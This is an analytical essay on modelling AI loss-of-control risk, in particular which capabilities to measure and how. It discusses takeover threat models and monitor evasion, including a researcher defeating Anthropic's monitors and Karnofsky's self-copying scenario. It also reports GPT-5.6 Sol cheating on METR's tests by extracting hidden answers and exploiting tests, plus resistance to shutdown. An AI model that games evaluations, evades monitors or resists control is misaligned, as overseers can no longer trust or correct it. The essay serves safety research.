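# Which capabilities belong in the capability term of loss-of-control risk models

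## What the capability term does in a loss-of-control risk model

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside effective human control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. This is close to the definition in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from nominees of more than thirty countries. Other definitions set a lower bar. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which defines the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a company could not stop an agent for an afternoon before regaining control, the incident would arguably meet the European definition but not the stricter one in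 the *International AI Safety Report*.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, point out that by the time a loss of control is obvious, it may be too late to prevent it. Researchers therefore estimate the risk with models that split the event into parts they can examine beforehand. One part is capability, meaning what the system can do. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree on which combination or level of capabilities a loss of control would require, so anyone who builds such a model has to choose what to measure.

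### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, AI systems work against oversight by concealing their actions, disabling monitoring, resisting shutdown or copying themselves to machines their developers do not run. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions to AI systems until oversight no longer works. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) attributes this handover to competitive pressure and trust in the systems' decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to check.

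*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants, counts both the active and passive kinds as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues and Uuk and colleagues analyse only the active kind. Passive loss of control tends to be slow, but speed does not distinguish the two, since a system could also actively wear down oversight over years.

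Capability affects both active and passive loss of control, but in different ways. In active loss of control, the system's skill affects whether its attempt succeeds. Passive loss of control involves no attempt and can result from ordinary competence. For example, a system that never conceals anything could become competent enough at its job that it ends up allocating a bank's credit in a way no employee can follow. A risk model that covers only attempts and their success will leave out such cases. It will also leave out some interactions between the two kinds. An organisation that has stopped checking its agents' work, for instance, has made a later attempt easier, whether or not anyone intended it.

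### Attempt and success

The simplest model of active loss of control has two factors:

P(loss of control) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The vertical bar means "given", and both probabilities refer to a stated system, setting and period. If active loss of control requires an attempt, the equation holds by arithmetic. Only the analyst's estimates of the factors are contestable.

P(attempt) depends on the system's propensity, meaning how likely it is to make such an attempt when it could. People can also cause an attempt by instructing a system to undermine control, though many assessments leave that case out. For example, Anthropic (2025) excluded threats that center on people deliberately causing harm from a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

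P(success | attempt) depends on the system's capability (c), its affordances (a) and the safeguards around it (g). Affordances are the access, permissions and resources that a deployment gives the system, as distinct from its own skill. Safeguards are the monitoring, restrictions and responses that hinder an attempt. If we write this probability as f(c, a, g), the capability term describes how f changes with c while a and g stay fixed.

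The distinction between capability and affordance is easiest to see when only one of them changes. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software has almost nothing to use that skill on if it runs on a machine with no network connection. If the model gets an administrator's password and an internet connection, it has the same skill but far more opportunity to use it. Bengio and colleagues compare deployments, noting that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

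Experimental evidence suggests that the environment alone can determine the outcome. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the earlier Missing Boundary study, which tested every combination of goal pressure, constraint strength and the presence or absence of an unsafe opportunity over 1,800 runs. The harmful effect appeared only when constraints were weakened and the agent had an unsafe opportunity it could act on, and it disappeared when the experimenters restored the constraint. A capability score therefore implies no particular chance of success unless the agent's affordances and the safeguards around it are also specified.

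The competing-hazards paper also faults most benchmarks for reporting a single rate of bad outcomes. Few of them distinguish attempts that a barrier blocked from attempts that it let through. A rate of 1% could come from a system that tries 2% of the time and succeeds in half its attempts, or from one that tries half the time and succeeds in 2% of them. Better training against misbehaviour is the natural remedy for the system that tries often, but tighter permissions would probably work better for the one that tries rarely and succeeds more often.

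Because capability is so uncertain, some analysts base their advice on other factors, such as deployment context, affordances and permissions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025). The playbook's reason is that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be more intuitive, but policymakers could not use it yet. Its advice is sensible for someone who has to set permissions this year, but it does not settle how much access is safe for a particular system, which depends on what the system could do with that access.

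The factors also partly overlap. Some abilities raise both the chance of an attempt and its chance of success. For example, a system that can recognise when nobody is watching can also choose when to act. Uuk and colleagues note that capability and propensity are sometimes hard to separate, and that whether safeguards suffice depends on how capable the constrained system is. If a system persuades an engineer to widen its permissions, an analyst could record the gain as either capability or affordance. A workable convention is to count as affordances only what the system holds when the attempt begins, and to credit anything it gains afterwards to capability.

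### Means, motive and opportunity

Recent assessments often describe all this in terms of means, motive and opportunity, borrowed from criminal investigation. Means corresponds to capability, motive to propensity, and opportunity to affordances and gaps in the safeguards. Huang and colleagues find this framing in risk reports from Anthropic and from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) divides its assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI into three questions: what the agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether attempts could succeed given the safeguards. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* explicitly sorts the findings under motive, opportunity and means.

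METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The two conclusions cover the same agents and companies but use different definitions of success, so a capability term needs a definition of success before it can have a value.

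The agents behind these findings had uneven skills. METR found them completing projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in reimplementing a program or searching for vulnerabilities. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary. An analyst who looked only at the software projects would probably have overestimated the agents' chances of keeping a large deployment hidden.

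METR also tested the safeguards directly by having one of its researchers spend three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It considered the same feat very hard for current models, because they do their hardest thinking in written text that monitors can read. An expert's skill at defeating monitors is therefore a poor guide to a model's success when only the model has to plan in view of the monitors.

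Huang and colleagues turned the framing into a score by measuring misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion with 29 tasks and multiplying the three results. They then compared the score with how often 13 models failed in 400 simulated cases. Across models, the score had a linear correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate; across individual model-scenario pairs, the correlation was 0.57. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the team attributes to monitoring evasion.

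This is useful evidence that capability alone does not determine the outcome, but some of the correlation comes from the study's design. The team built each scenario from the same aspects that the score measures, and counted a failure only when a model both completed the risky objective and escaped the monitor.

The other reservation is about what counts as a capability. Huang and colleagues put autonomy, cyber skill and knowledge of weapons of mass destruction under capability, but put deception, persuasion and situational awareness (a system's grasp of what it is and whether it is under test) under monitoring evasion. Bengio and colleagues list these last three as capabilities. They also fit the definition of the capability term given above, since they are things a system can do that help an attempt succeed. A capability score that included them might have explained much more of the difference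 between the models.

### How far the capability term moves the estimate

Because the two factors multiply, an error in either one changes the result by the same proportion. Suppose the chance of an attempt over some period is 2%, a figure invented only to show the arithmetic.

| Chance of an attempt | Chance of success, given an attempt | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
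| 2% | 50% | 1% |

Two analysts could agree on propensity, affordances and safeguards and still produce estimates that differ fiftyfold, because they measured different skills. One tests whether the system can rent servers and keep copies of itself running, finds that it fails the identity checks, and sets the capability term at 1%. The other finds that it can finish weeks of software engineering without help and sets the term at 50%. Both ran their tests correctly, but they disagree about which test indicates whether the system would succeed.

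Whether the choice of skill is the largest source of disagreement depends on how much estimates of propensity vary. It would be the largest if informed estimates ranged only from 1% to 4%, but not if they ranged over a factor of a thousand. Once a system would succeed nearly every time it tried, more skill adds almost nothing to the risk, and the remaining risk depends on whether the system tries.

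Repeated opportunities somewhat reduce the success rate's proportional effect on total risk. If a system has n independent opportunities, tries at each with probability p, and succeeds with probability s when it tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ. With p at 2% and n at 100, success rates of 1%, 10% and 50% give totals of about 2%, 18% and 63%, so a fifty-fold increase in the success rate raises the total about thirty-two-fold.

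It is doubtful, however, that attempts are independent. A system that fails because it lacks a skill will tend to fail at the same point each time, and a failure that people notice gives them a reason to tighten the safeguards. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic uses the second point in its August 2026 risk report, arguing that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, that monitoring would cover some of them, and that staff would detect at least one and respond.

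### Three ways to fill the term

An analyst can fill the capability term with a general index, a single number for overall competence estimated from results on many tasks. This puts many systems on one scale and allows comparison over time. The analyst can instead use one specific skill, such as self-replication or cyber intrusion, on the theory that an attempt's success depends on it. A third option is a capability profile, which lists a system's levels on several skills separately. A profile preserves the most information, but the analyst still has to turn it into a probability, and Uuk and colleagues observe that no validated model specifies how the relevant properties combine.

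The best choice of capabilities may depend on the pathway, the sequence of steps by which control could be lost, because different steps require different skills. According to the blog post, Anthropic's August 2026 report distinguishes eight pathways. In one, a model obtains its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and runs itself on outside computers. In another, it secretly puts less than full effort into safety research. The first model needs to get hardware and keep it, while the second needs no hardware but must judge how much poor work reviewers will attribute to the difficulty of the research.

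There is little direct evidence on any of these measures. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties relevant to loss of control, covering systems available up to mid-2025, and rated none of them high on external validity, the degree to which a finding carries over to real deployments. Using any candidate for the capability term therefore requires extrapolating from a test to an attempt against real defences. The choice between candidates depends on which best predicts success for a given pathway. A measure can closely track general AI progress and still predict success badly if attempts tend to fail at a step that requires an ability the measure barely tests.

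## General competence as a single number

A general index is the easiest measure to use in the capability term, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, already publishes one for more than 260 models. The index would be enough by itself if the skills that determine whether an attempt succeeds rose with overall competence, and if analysts knew which index value corresponds to a dangerous level of each skill. There is good evidence that many skills rise together, but very little about which index values are dangerous.

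### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark separates models only over a narrow range of ability, since weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. Two models released three years apart may therefore have no informative benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to newer data.

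The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model has to gain about 35 index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21.

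Capability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so the analyst looks for the values that best reproduce the available scores. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which means most pairs of model and benchmark had no score. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as a model released between them shares some with each.

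The scores do not determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an index value has meaning only in comparison with other models. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. This matters for loss of control because a system trained mainly for cyber intrusion could be dangerous at a modest index value.

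### METR's time horizon

An index value of 150 gives little idea of what a model can do. A time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day and recording how consistently it finishes each. METR then works out the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

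This last step fits a curve to the results. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so the chance that a model completes a task of human length t takes the form

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. However, Epoch AI infers difficulty from models' scores, while METR bases it on how long people take to complete the task.

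The horizon is measured in human time, which anyone can understand, but human time is a good measure of difficulty only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Some steps of an escape probably don't fit that pattern. An identity check might take a person five minutes and still stop a model that can do programming work that would take a person a week.

The 50% success rate is also somewhat arbitrary for this purpose. A system that can retry unnoticed may need only an even chance of success at each step. If one failure would alert the staff, the system needs a much higher success rate, and its 50% horizon overstates the length of the tasks it could attempt with little risk of detection.

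Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's competence. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every test case but very rarely passed manual review.

The two measures agree closely even though they are constructed differently. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The median was 62% among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison. Their conversion formula, time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), gives about four minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and about three hours for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons among the inputs to the index, so the current versions agree partly because one is used to calculate the other.

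### Evidence for a general factor

Two general measures could agree simply because both draw heavily on coding and reasoning tasks. Factor analysis tests more directly whether skills vary together. This statistical technique finds how few hidden variables can account for the correlations among many test scores. The general factor is the component that most of the scores share.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, applied the technique to the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. All the scores came from a leaderboard whose operator runs every test itself in the same way. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A standard comparison with random data supported keeping a single factor. Zhu still extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, and the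 first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share.

Release date may explain some of the first factor's dominance. Newer models tend to have more computing power, better data and better training, which improves most of their scores at once. Zhu therefore subtracted from each score the part that release date would predict and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, but the 95% interval on that drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points. The data are therefore compatible with release date explaining anywhere from none of the first factor's share to over 40% of it.

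Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar result using model size instead of release date. According to Zhu, a plain factor analysis of Kearns's data gave a single factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and tracked the number of parameters in a model. After Kearns removed the variation that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for scale, and that researchers should treat size as a cause of capabilities, not as a capability itself.

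This is only partly a problem for a risk model. As long as developers keep improving models broadly, the shared causes will raise many skills together, and an index will remain useful for forecasting the next generation of models. It is less reliable for comparing two models released in the same month, or for judging a model whose developer trained it heavily on a single skill.

Researchers also disagree on how many factors there are. Zhu cites Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three factors among 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues (2026), who found eight among 60. Zhu notes that the count depends partly on the rule for keeping a factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor across 156 models on ten benchmarks, but also found strong models failing at simple tasks. A general factor is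 therefore compatible with large gaps in what a model can do. On a test of searching boxes for hidden tokens, for example, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when given only images and 0.99 when also given text, although the text added no information about the state of the search.

For the capability term, how well a single number predicts an untested skill matters more than how many factors there are. Zhu tested this on four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tool use. He held out each in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A single index, the plain average of the other scores, explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%.

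The improvement was small but statistically significant under the linear methods, which predicted the economic benchmarks best. Under methods built from decision trees, the improvement became a decline. A second or third dimension probably carries some real information, but this sample gives no strong reason to abandon a single number for predicting professional work.

The 77% figure may not hold for other skills, such as persuasion. The eleven predictors included the other three economic benchmarks, so some of the accuracy may have come from their similarity to the held-out test. A skill unlike any in the set would probably be harder to predict. The figure also applies only to the plain average. When Zhu used only the first of the three factors as the predictor, it explained 11%.

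### Why correlation does not establish level

A correlation across models shows whether models that are better at one skill are also better at another. The capability term, however, must measure how good a particular model is at the skill an attempt would need. Factor analysis cannot provide this, because the analyst first rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread, which removes the information about how high the scores were.

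Suppose that skills X and Y both follow the Epoch formula exactly. I have invented their parameters: both have a slope of 4, but X has a difficulty of 2.00 and Y has a difficulty of 3.65. Assume also that the best available model gains 0.55 units of capability a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for frontier models.

| Year | Capability of the best model | Success at X | Success at Y |
|---|---|---|---|
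| 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.55 | 90% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.10 | 99% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.65 | 99.9% | 50% |

The four models rank in the same order on both skills, so the rank correlation is perfect. Even so, the best model reaches 50% on Y three years later than on X. If an attempt depends on Y, an analyst who judged the year-1 model by its score on X would set the chance of success at 90% when it is 1%. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an analyst who tests only Y when the attempt requires only X will see almost no capability in a model that would succeed 90% of the time.

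The Epoch formula can represent levels through the difficulty it assigns to each benchmark. If the index included a realistic test of whether a model can rent servers and run on them, the test's fitted difficulty would be roughly the index value at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. But Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, and that these estimates are much more uncertain, because few models have done well on them. A test of a dangerous skill that no model has yet mastered would have the same problem, so the estimate would be least reliable before models acquire the skill, when a warning would be most useful.

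Indices for single domains help less with this problem than they appear to. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, but rescales each one so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Domain-specific ECI*). The two models are therefore 20 points apart in every domain, even if the actual progress between them was greater in some domains than in others.

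A sudden jump in cyber skill still shows up in the rescaled scores. Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. But the scores cannot show whether cyber skill is gradually pulling away from general competence.

### Which takeover-relevant skills the benchmarks cover

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks is designed to measure a takeover-relevant skill, meaning one that would make an attempt to escape or defeat human control more likely to succeed. They cover professional work, banking and customer-service workflows, command-line tasks, scientific knowledge and coding, long documents, and following instructions. The command-line tasks come closest, since an escaping system would need to operate computers that way, but ordinary competence at a terminal falls far short of the skill needed to break into someone else's machine.

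The 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used include one clear test of a dangerous skill, Cybench. It consists of 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors find and exploit flaws that the organisers have planted. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks AI progress on dangerous skills, lists Cybench under cyber-offence.

Epoch AI's current list of 59 benchmarks still has Cybench and adds another cyber benchmark, ExploitBench. It also includes PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can carry out a stage of training AI models and is therefore relevant to AI research automation. The list has no recognisable test of self-replication, persuading people or evading monitors. Epoch AI says the general pool contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", so it added 34 more to build its cyber index.

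A model could therefore become much more persuasive without any change in its general index. Its persuasiveness may still have risen along with its other skills, but researchers cannot confirm this from the benchmarks in the index. Zhu similarly notes that when a new test is added to a leaderboard and nothing already there resembles the ability it measures, researchers have to check the test against some outside criterion. For loss of control, that would mean direct tests of the skill or evidence from real incidents.

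### Human-level competence in large numbers

The case for general competence is stronger if AI systems become able to do nearly everything people can. Holden Karnofsky makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He first recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older argument, in which a system far more intelligent than people defeats them through extraordinary hacking, manipulation or weapons research. Karnofsky then argues that AI systems would not need superhuman skill, because ordinary human ability would be enough if there were enough systems.

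Karnofsky's argument starts from a system that can do roughly anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using forecasts of the computing power required from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, he calculates that the computers used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal in number to perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines. If they all worked together against people, he thinks they could probably secure some servers against shutdown and expand from there.

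If this is right, the capability term must include the number and speed of the copies as well as their competence. N copies working for a year at v times human speed do N × v person-years of work, so 200 million copies at ten times human speed would do two billion person-years of work in a year.

However, the number of copies and their speed are only partly interchangeable. Extra copies help with work that can be divided up, such as searching a million programs for flaws. When each step depends on the result of the one before, only faster copies shorten the job, and they may finish it before defenders have time to respond.

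A general index doesn't measure speed or price, and Ho and colleagues say explicitly that their capability scores leave out both. Two models with the same index value could therefore pose very different risks if one costs a hundredth as much to run. Copies that a developer is already running count as an affordance, while any that the system adds during the attempt count towards its capability.

As support for using an index, the argument is weakest in its opening assumption that the system can do anything a remote worker can do. Such a system has no serious gaps, but an index is closer to an average, and a high average can hide a gap in one essential skill. More copies will not necessarily fill that gap, since a hundred million copies may all fail the same identity check.

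In Karnofsky's account, the copies would avoid shutdown partly by persuading people to rent servers for them, finding security holes and faking signs of normal work. A human-level generalist would have these skills by definition, but a real model with a high index value might not, so someone still has to check for them.

The case for a general index is stronger for passive loss of control, because people can hand over more decisions to a system that can do more kinds of work. The Cold Takes essay describes such a handover, in which AI systems take part in high-level company decisions and perhaps operate vehicles and military drones. Karnofsky assumes that the systems are secretly hostile, but a similar handover could happen if none of them were. Zhu's economic benchmarks try to measure ordinary professional work, which the single index predicted fairly well. Adoption would still depend on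 price, regulation and trust, so the index is a better indicator of how much people could delegate than of how much they will.

### One time horizon as a limit on several threats

Evaluators have mostly used general measures to rule dangers out. METR's report on GPT-5, published in August 2025, used one time horizon to put an upper bound on the risk from several threats. If automating AI research and surviving as a self-copying system both require weeks of skilled work, a model that usually fails at tasks longer than a few hours is unlikely to manage either. The evaluator only needs to know that each threat requires long, reliable work, not exactly how skilled the model is at each one.

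METR concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through AI research automation or rogue replication. It extended that conclusion when it later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon it estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. The width of this range matters little if the threats require weeks of work, because even the upper end is under six hours.

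A limit of this kind fails if the model hides its ability during testing, or if the developer knows of strengths that the tests missed. For the GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI answered a checklist of assurances, and METR reports that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also expected extending the approach to much more capable models to take considerable work.

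By June 2026, METR (2026) had run into that difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software tasks. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. Sol's estimated horizon depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts.

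| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates differ about 24-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated that time horizons double roughly every five months, and at that rate the difference amounts to nearly two years of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

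For loss of control, there is no obviously correct way to score the cheating. The standard rule counts it as a failure, which makes sense for measuring software engineering, since a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But finding and exploiting a flaw in a restricted environment is close to what an escape would require. Counting the cheating as a success could overstate the model's engineering ability, since it may have found a shortcut instead of doing weeks of work. It is more useful to report the exploits separately, as evidence of both cyber skill and propensity.

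METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, together with the long-term trend, suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. METR therefore replaced one general measure with others, relying partly on the developer's figures. That may be reasonable for AI research, which depends heavily on the skills those benchmarks test. It is weaker evidence about self-replication or persuasion, so an evaluator who can no longer point to a low time horizon has to test those skills directly.

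## Lists of takeover-relevant skills and a test for what belongs on them

An analyst who wants to test skills directly must first decide which ones to test. Researchers have published lists of candidates since at least 2014. The lists overlap a good deal, but researchers compiled them with different outcomes in mind, and several include items that are not skills. Copying one of these lists into the capability term would add some entries that don't affect whether an attempt succeeds and others that count the same risk twice.

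### Superpowers and crucial capabilities

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, explains what each would be for. Intelligence amplification would let a system make itself more intelligent, and strategising would let it overcome opposition to reach distant goals. It could use social manipulation to win support and talk its way out of human control. Hacking would get it hardware and money, technology research would get it military force and surveillance, and economic productivity would fund the rest.

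Bostrom defined these powers relative to other agents, so a system could have one today and lose it once its opponents improve. He also expected some skills to produce others. A system with strong AI research skills, for example, might build itself the social skills it lacked. A low persuasion score is therefore less reassuring if the system is very good at AI research.

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) introduced the broader idea of crucial capabilities, which could lead to catastrophe and could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. On this view, a system that is mediocre at most things could still be dangerous if it is good enough at one thing that matters. In his blog summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala argues that there are several separate paths to disaster, any one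 of which would be enough. Most discussion had followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AI system that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He was responding to critics who correctly objected that such a specific story has many details that all have to come true.

Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, and official bodies have since published lists of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a non-exhaustive list of seven capabilities, including theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and intend. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a longer list that also covered offensive cyber skills, AI research and research in general. The 2026 table omits these, although the accompanying text still mentions offensive skills as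 a way for a system to stop people regaining control.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI system could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team left aside whether a system would try, so in principle they studied only its chance of success given an attempt. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that engineered pathogens or a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases might not. They also identified four requirements for causing extinction and concluded that a system lacking any of them would fail.

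| List | Skills | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity | None |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Agentic capabilities (planning and acting autonomously), deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, autonomous replication and adaptation | None |
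| EU Code of Practice (2025), selected items | Deception, self-replication and adaptation, AI research, situational awareness | Power-seeking, resistance to goal modification |
| RAND (2025) | Persuading people to help, hiding its actions, carrying on without people | An objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems |

Sotala and RAND seem to disagree about whether one capability is enough, partly because they consider different outcomes. Sotala considers catastrophe, while RAND considers extinction, which is much harder to cause. Vermeer says his team did not count even the collapse of society as success. Loss of control, as defined here, does not require anyone to die. A system could be impossible to shut down while people still run the power stations it depends on, so the ability to operate without people belongs on a list for extinction but not on every list for loss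 of control.

The Safety Report is closer to RAND on this question. It expects that a system would have to use several capabilities in sequence, over a long period and in real environments. This is compatible with Sotala's argument if each of his separate paths has several steps.

### Disagreement over the skills and their parts

In their playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the European Union's Code of Practice with the first Safety Report and found no consensus on the relevant capabilities. Both documents cover deception, self-replication, AI research and situational awareness, but the playbook lists persuasion, offensive cyber skills and theory of mind among the items found only in the Safety Report. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear consensus on which capabilities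 could lead to loss of control, or on how safeguards interact with them.

Researchers can also agree on a skill's name but disagree about what it covers. Stix and colleagues report that researchers who worry about autonomous replication and adaptation still disagree on whether a system would strictly need to copy itself. The boundaries between skills also change. Researchers at Google DeepMind first grouped deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, with other deception and persuasion risks. They later treated it as a separate area with its own subcategories.

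Agreeing on the level at which a skill becomes dangerous is even harder. In 2025, Anthropic set a threshold for AI research at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's first threshold for the same skill required that AI had already been used to speed up AI progress substantially. Because Anthropic's threshold concerns what a system can do and Google DeepMind's concerns the results of using it, a system that nobody had yet used could pass only Anthropic's. Stix and colleagues also point out that neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.

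There is also no accepted way to account for combinations of skills. A developer's thresholds usually apply to one capability at a time, so a system could stay just below every threshold and still be dangerous because its skills reinforce each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that poorly understood interactions make it hard to tell when a system has crossed a threshold.

For these reasons, a positive result on one test should not count as a demonstration of full loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats recent experiments on replication and shutdown resistance as evidence about specific components, not as evidence that current systems can cause the whole event.

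### Tendencies that appear on lists of skills

Two kinds of item in the table's right-hand column do not belong in the capability term. Power-seeking, resistance to goal modification and an objective of causing extinction concern what a system tries to do, so they belong to propensity. Control over physical systems is an affordance, or the result of other skills if the system has to gain it during the attempt.

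The wording of the lists adds to the confusion. The Safety Report classes deception and oversight evasion as capabilities but defines both as behaviours. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls deception a behaviour and reserves "skills" for things like persuasion and programming. Deception has two parts, how often a system tries to mislead people and how often they believe it, and only the second belongs in the capability term.

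The same problem affects the list used by Uuk and colleagues, who surveyed the threat models in the literature and extracted eight "capability-focused" properties. Three of them are not skills:

- Goal misgeneralisation means that a system has learned an unintended goal that happened to produce good results in training.
- Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how training or a test awards points.
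- Self-preservation, as Uuk and colleagues use the term, means trying to resist being shut down.

An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows why goal misgeneralisation is not a skill. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still navigate well, but it was pursuing the wrong goal.

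Putting such items in the capability term counts propensity twice. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of attempting a takeover and succeeds in 10% of attempts, for a risk of 0.2%. A second system has the same skills but resists shutdown more often, which raises its chance of an attempt to 4% and its risk to 0.4%. If the capability score also includes self-preservation, the second system will seem more capable. An analyst who therefore raised its success rate to 20% would get a risk of 0.8%, twice the correct figure.

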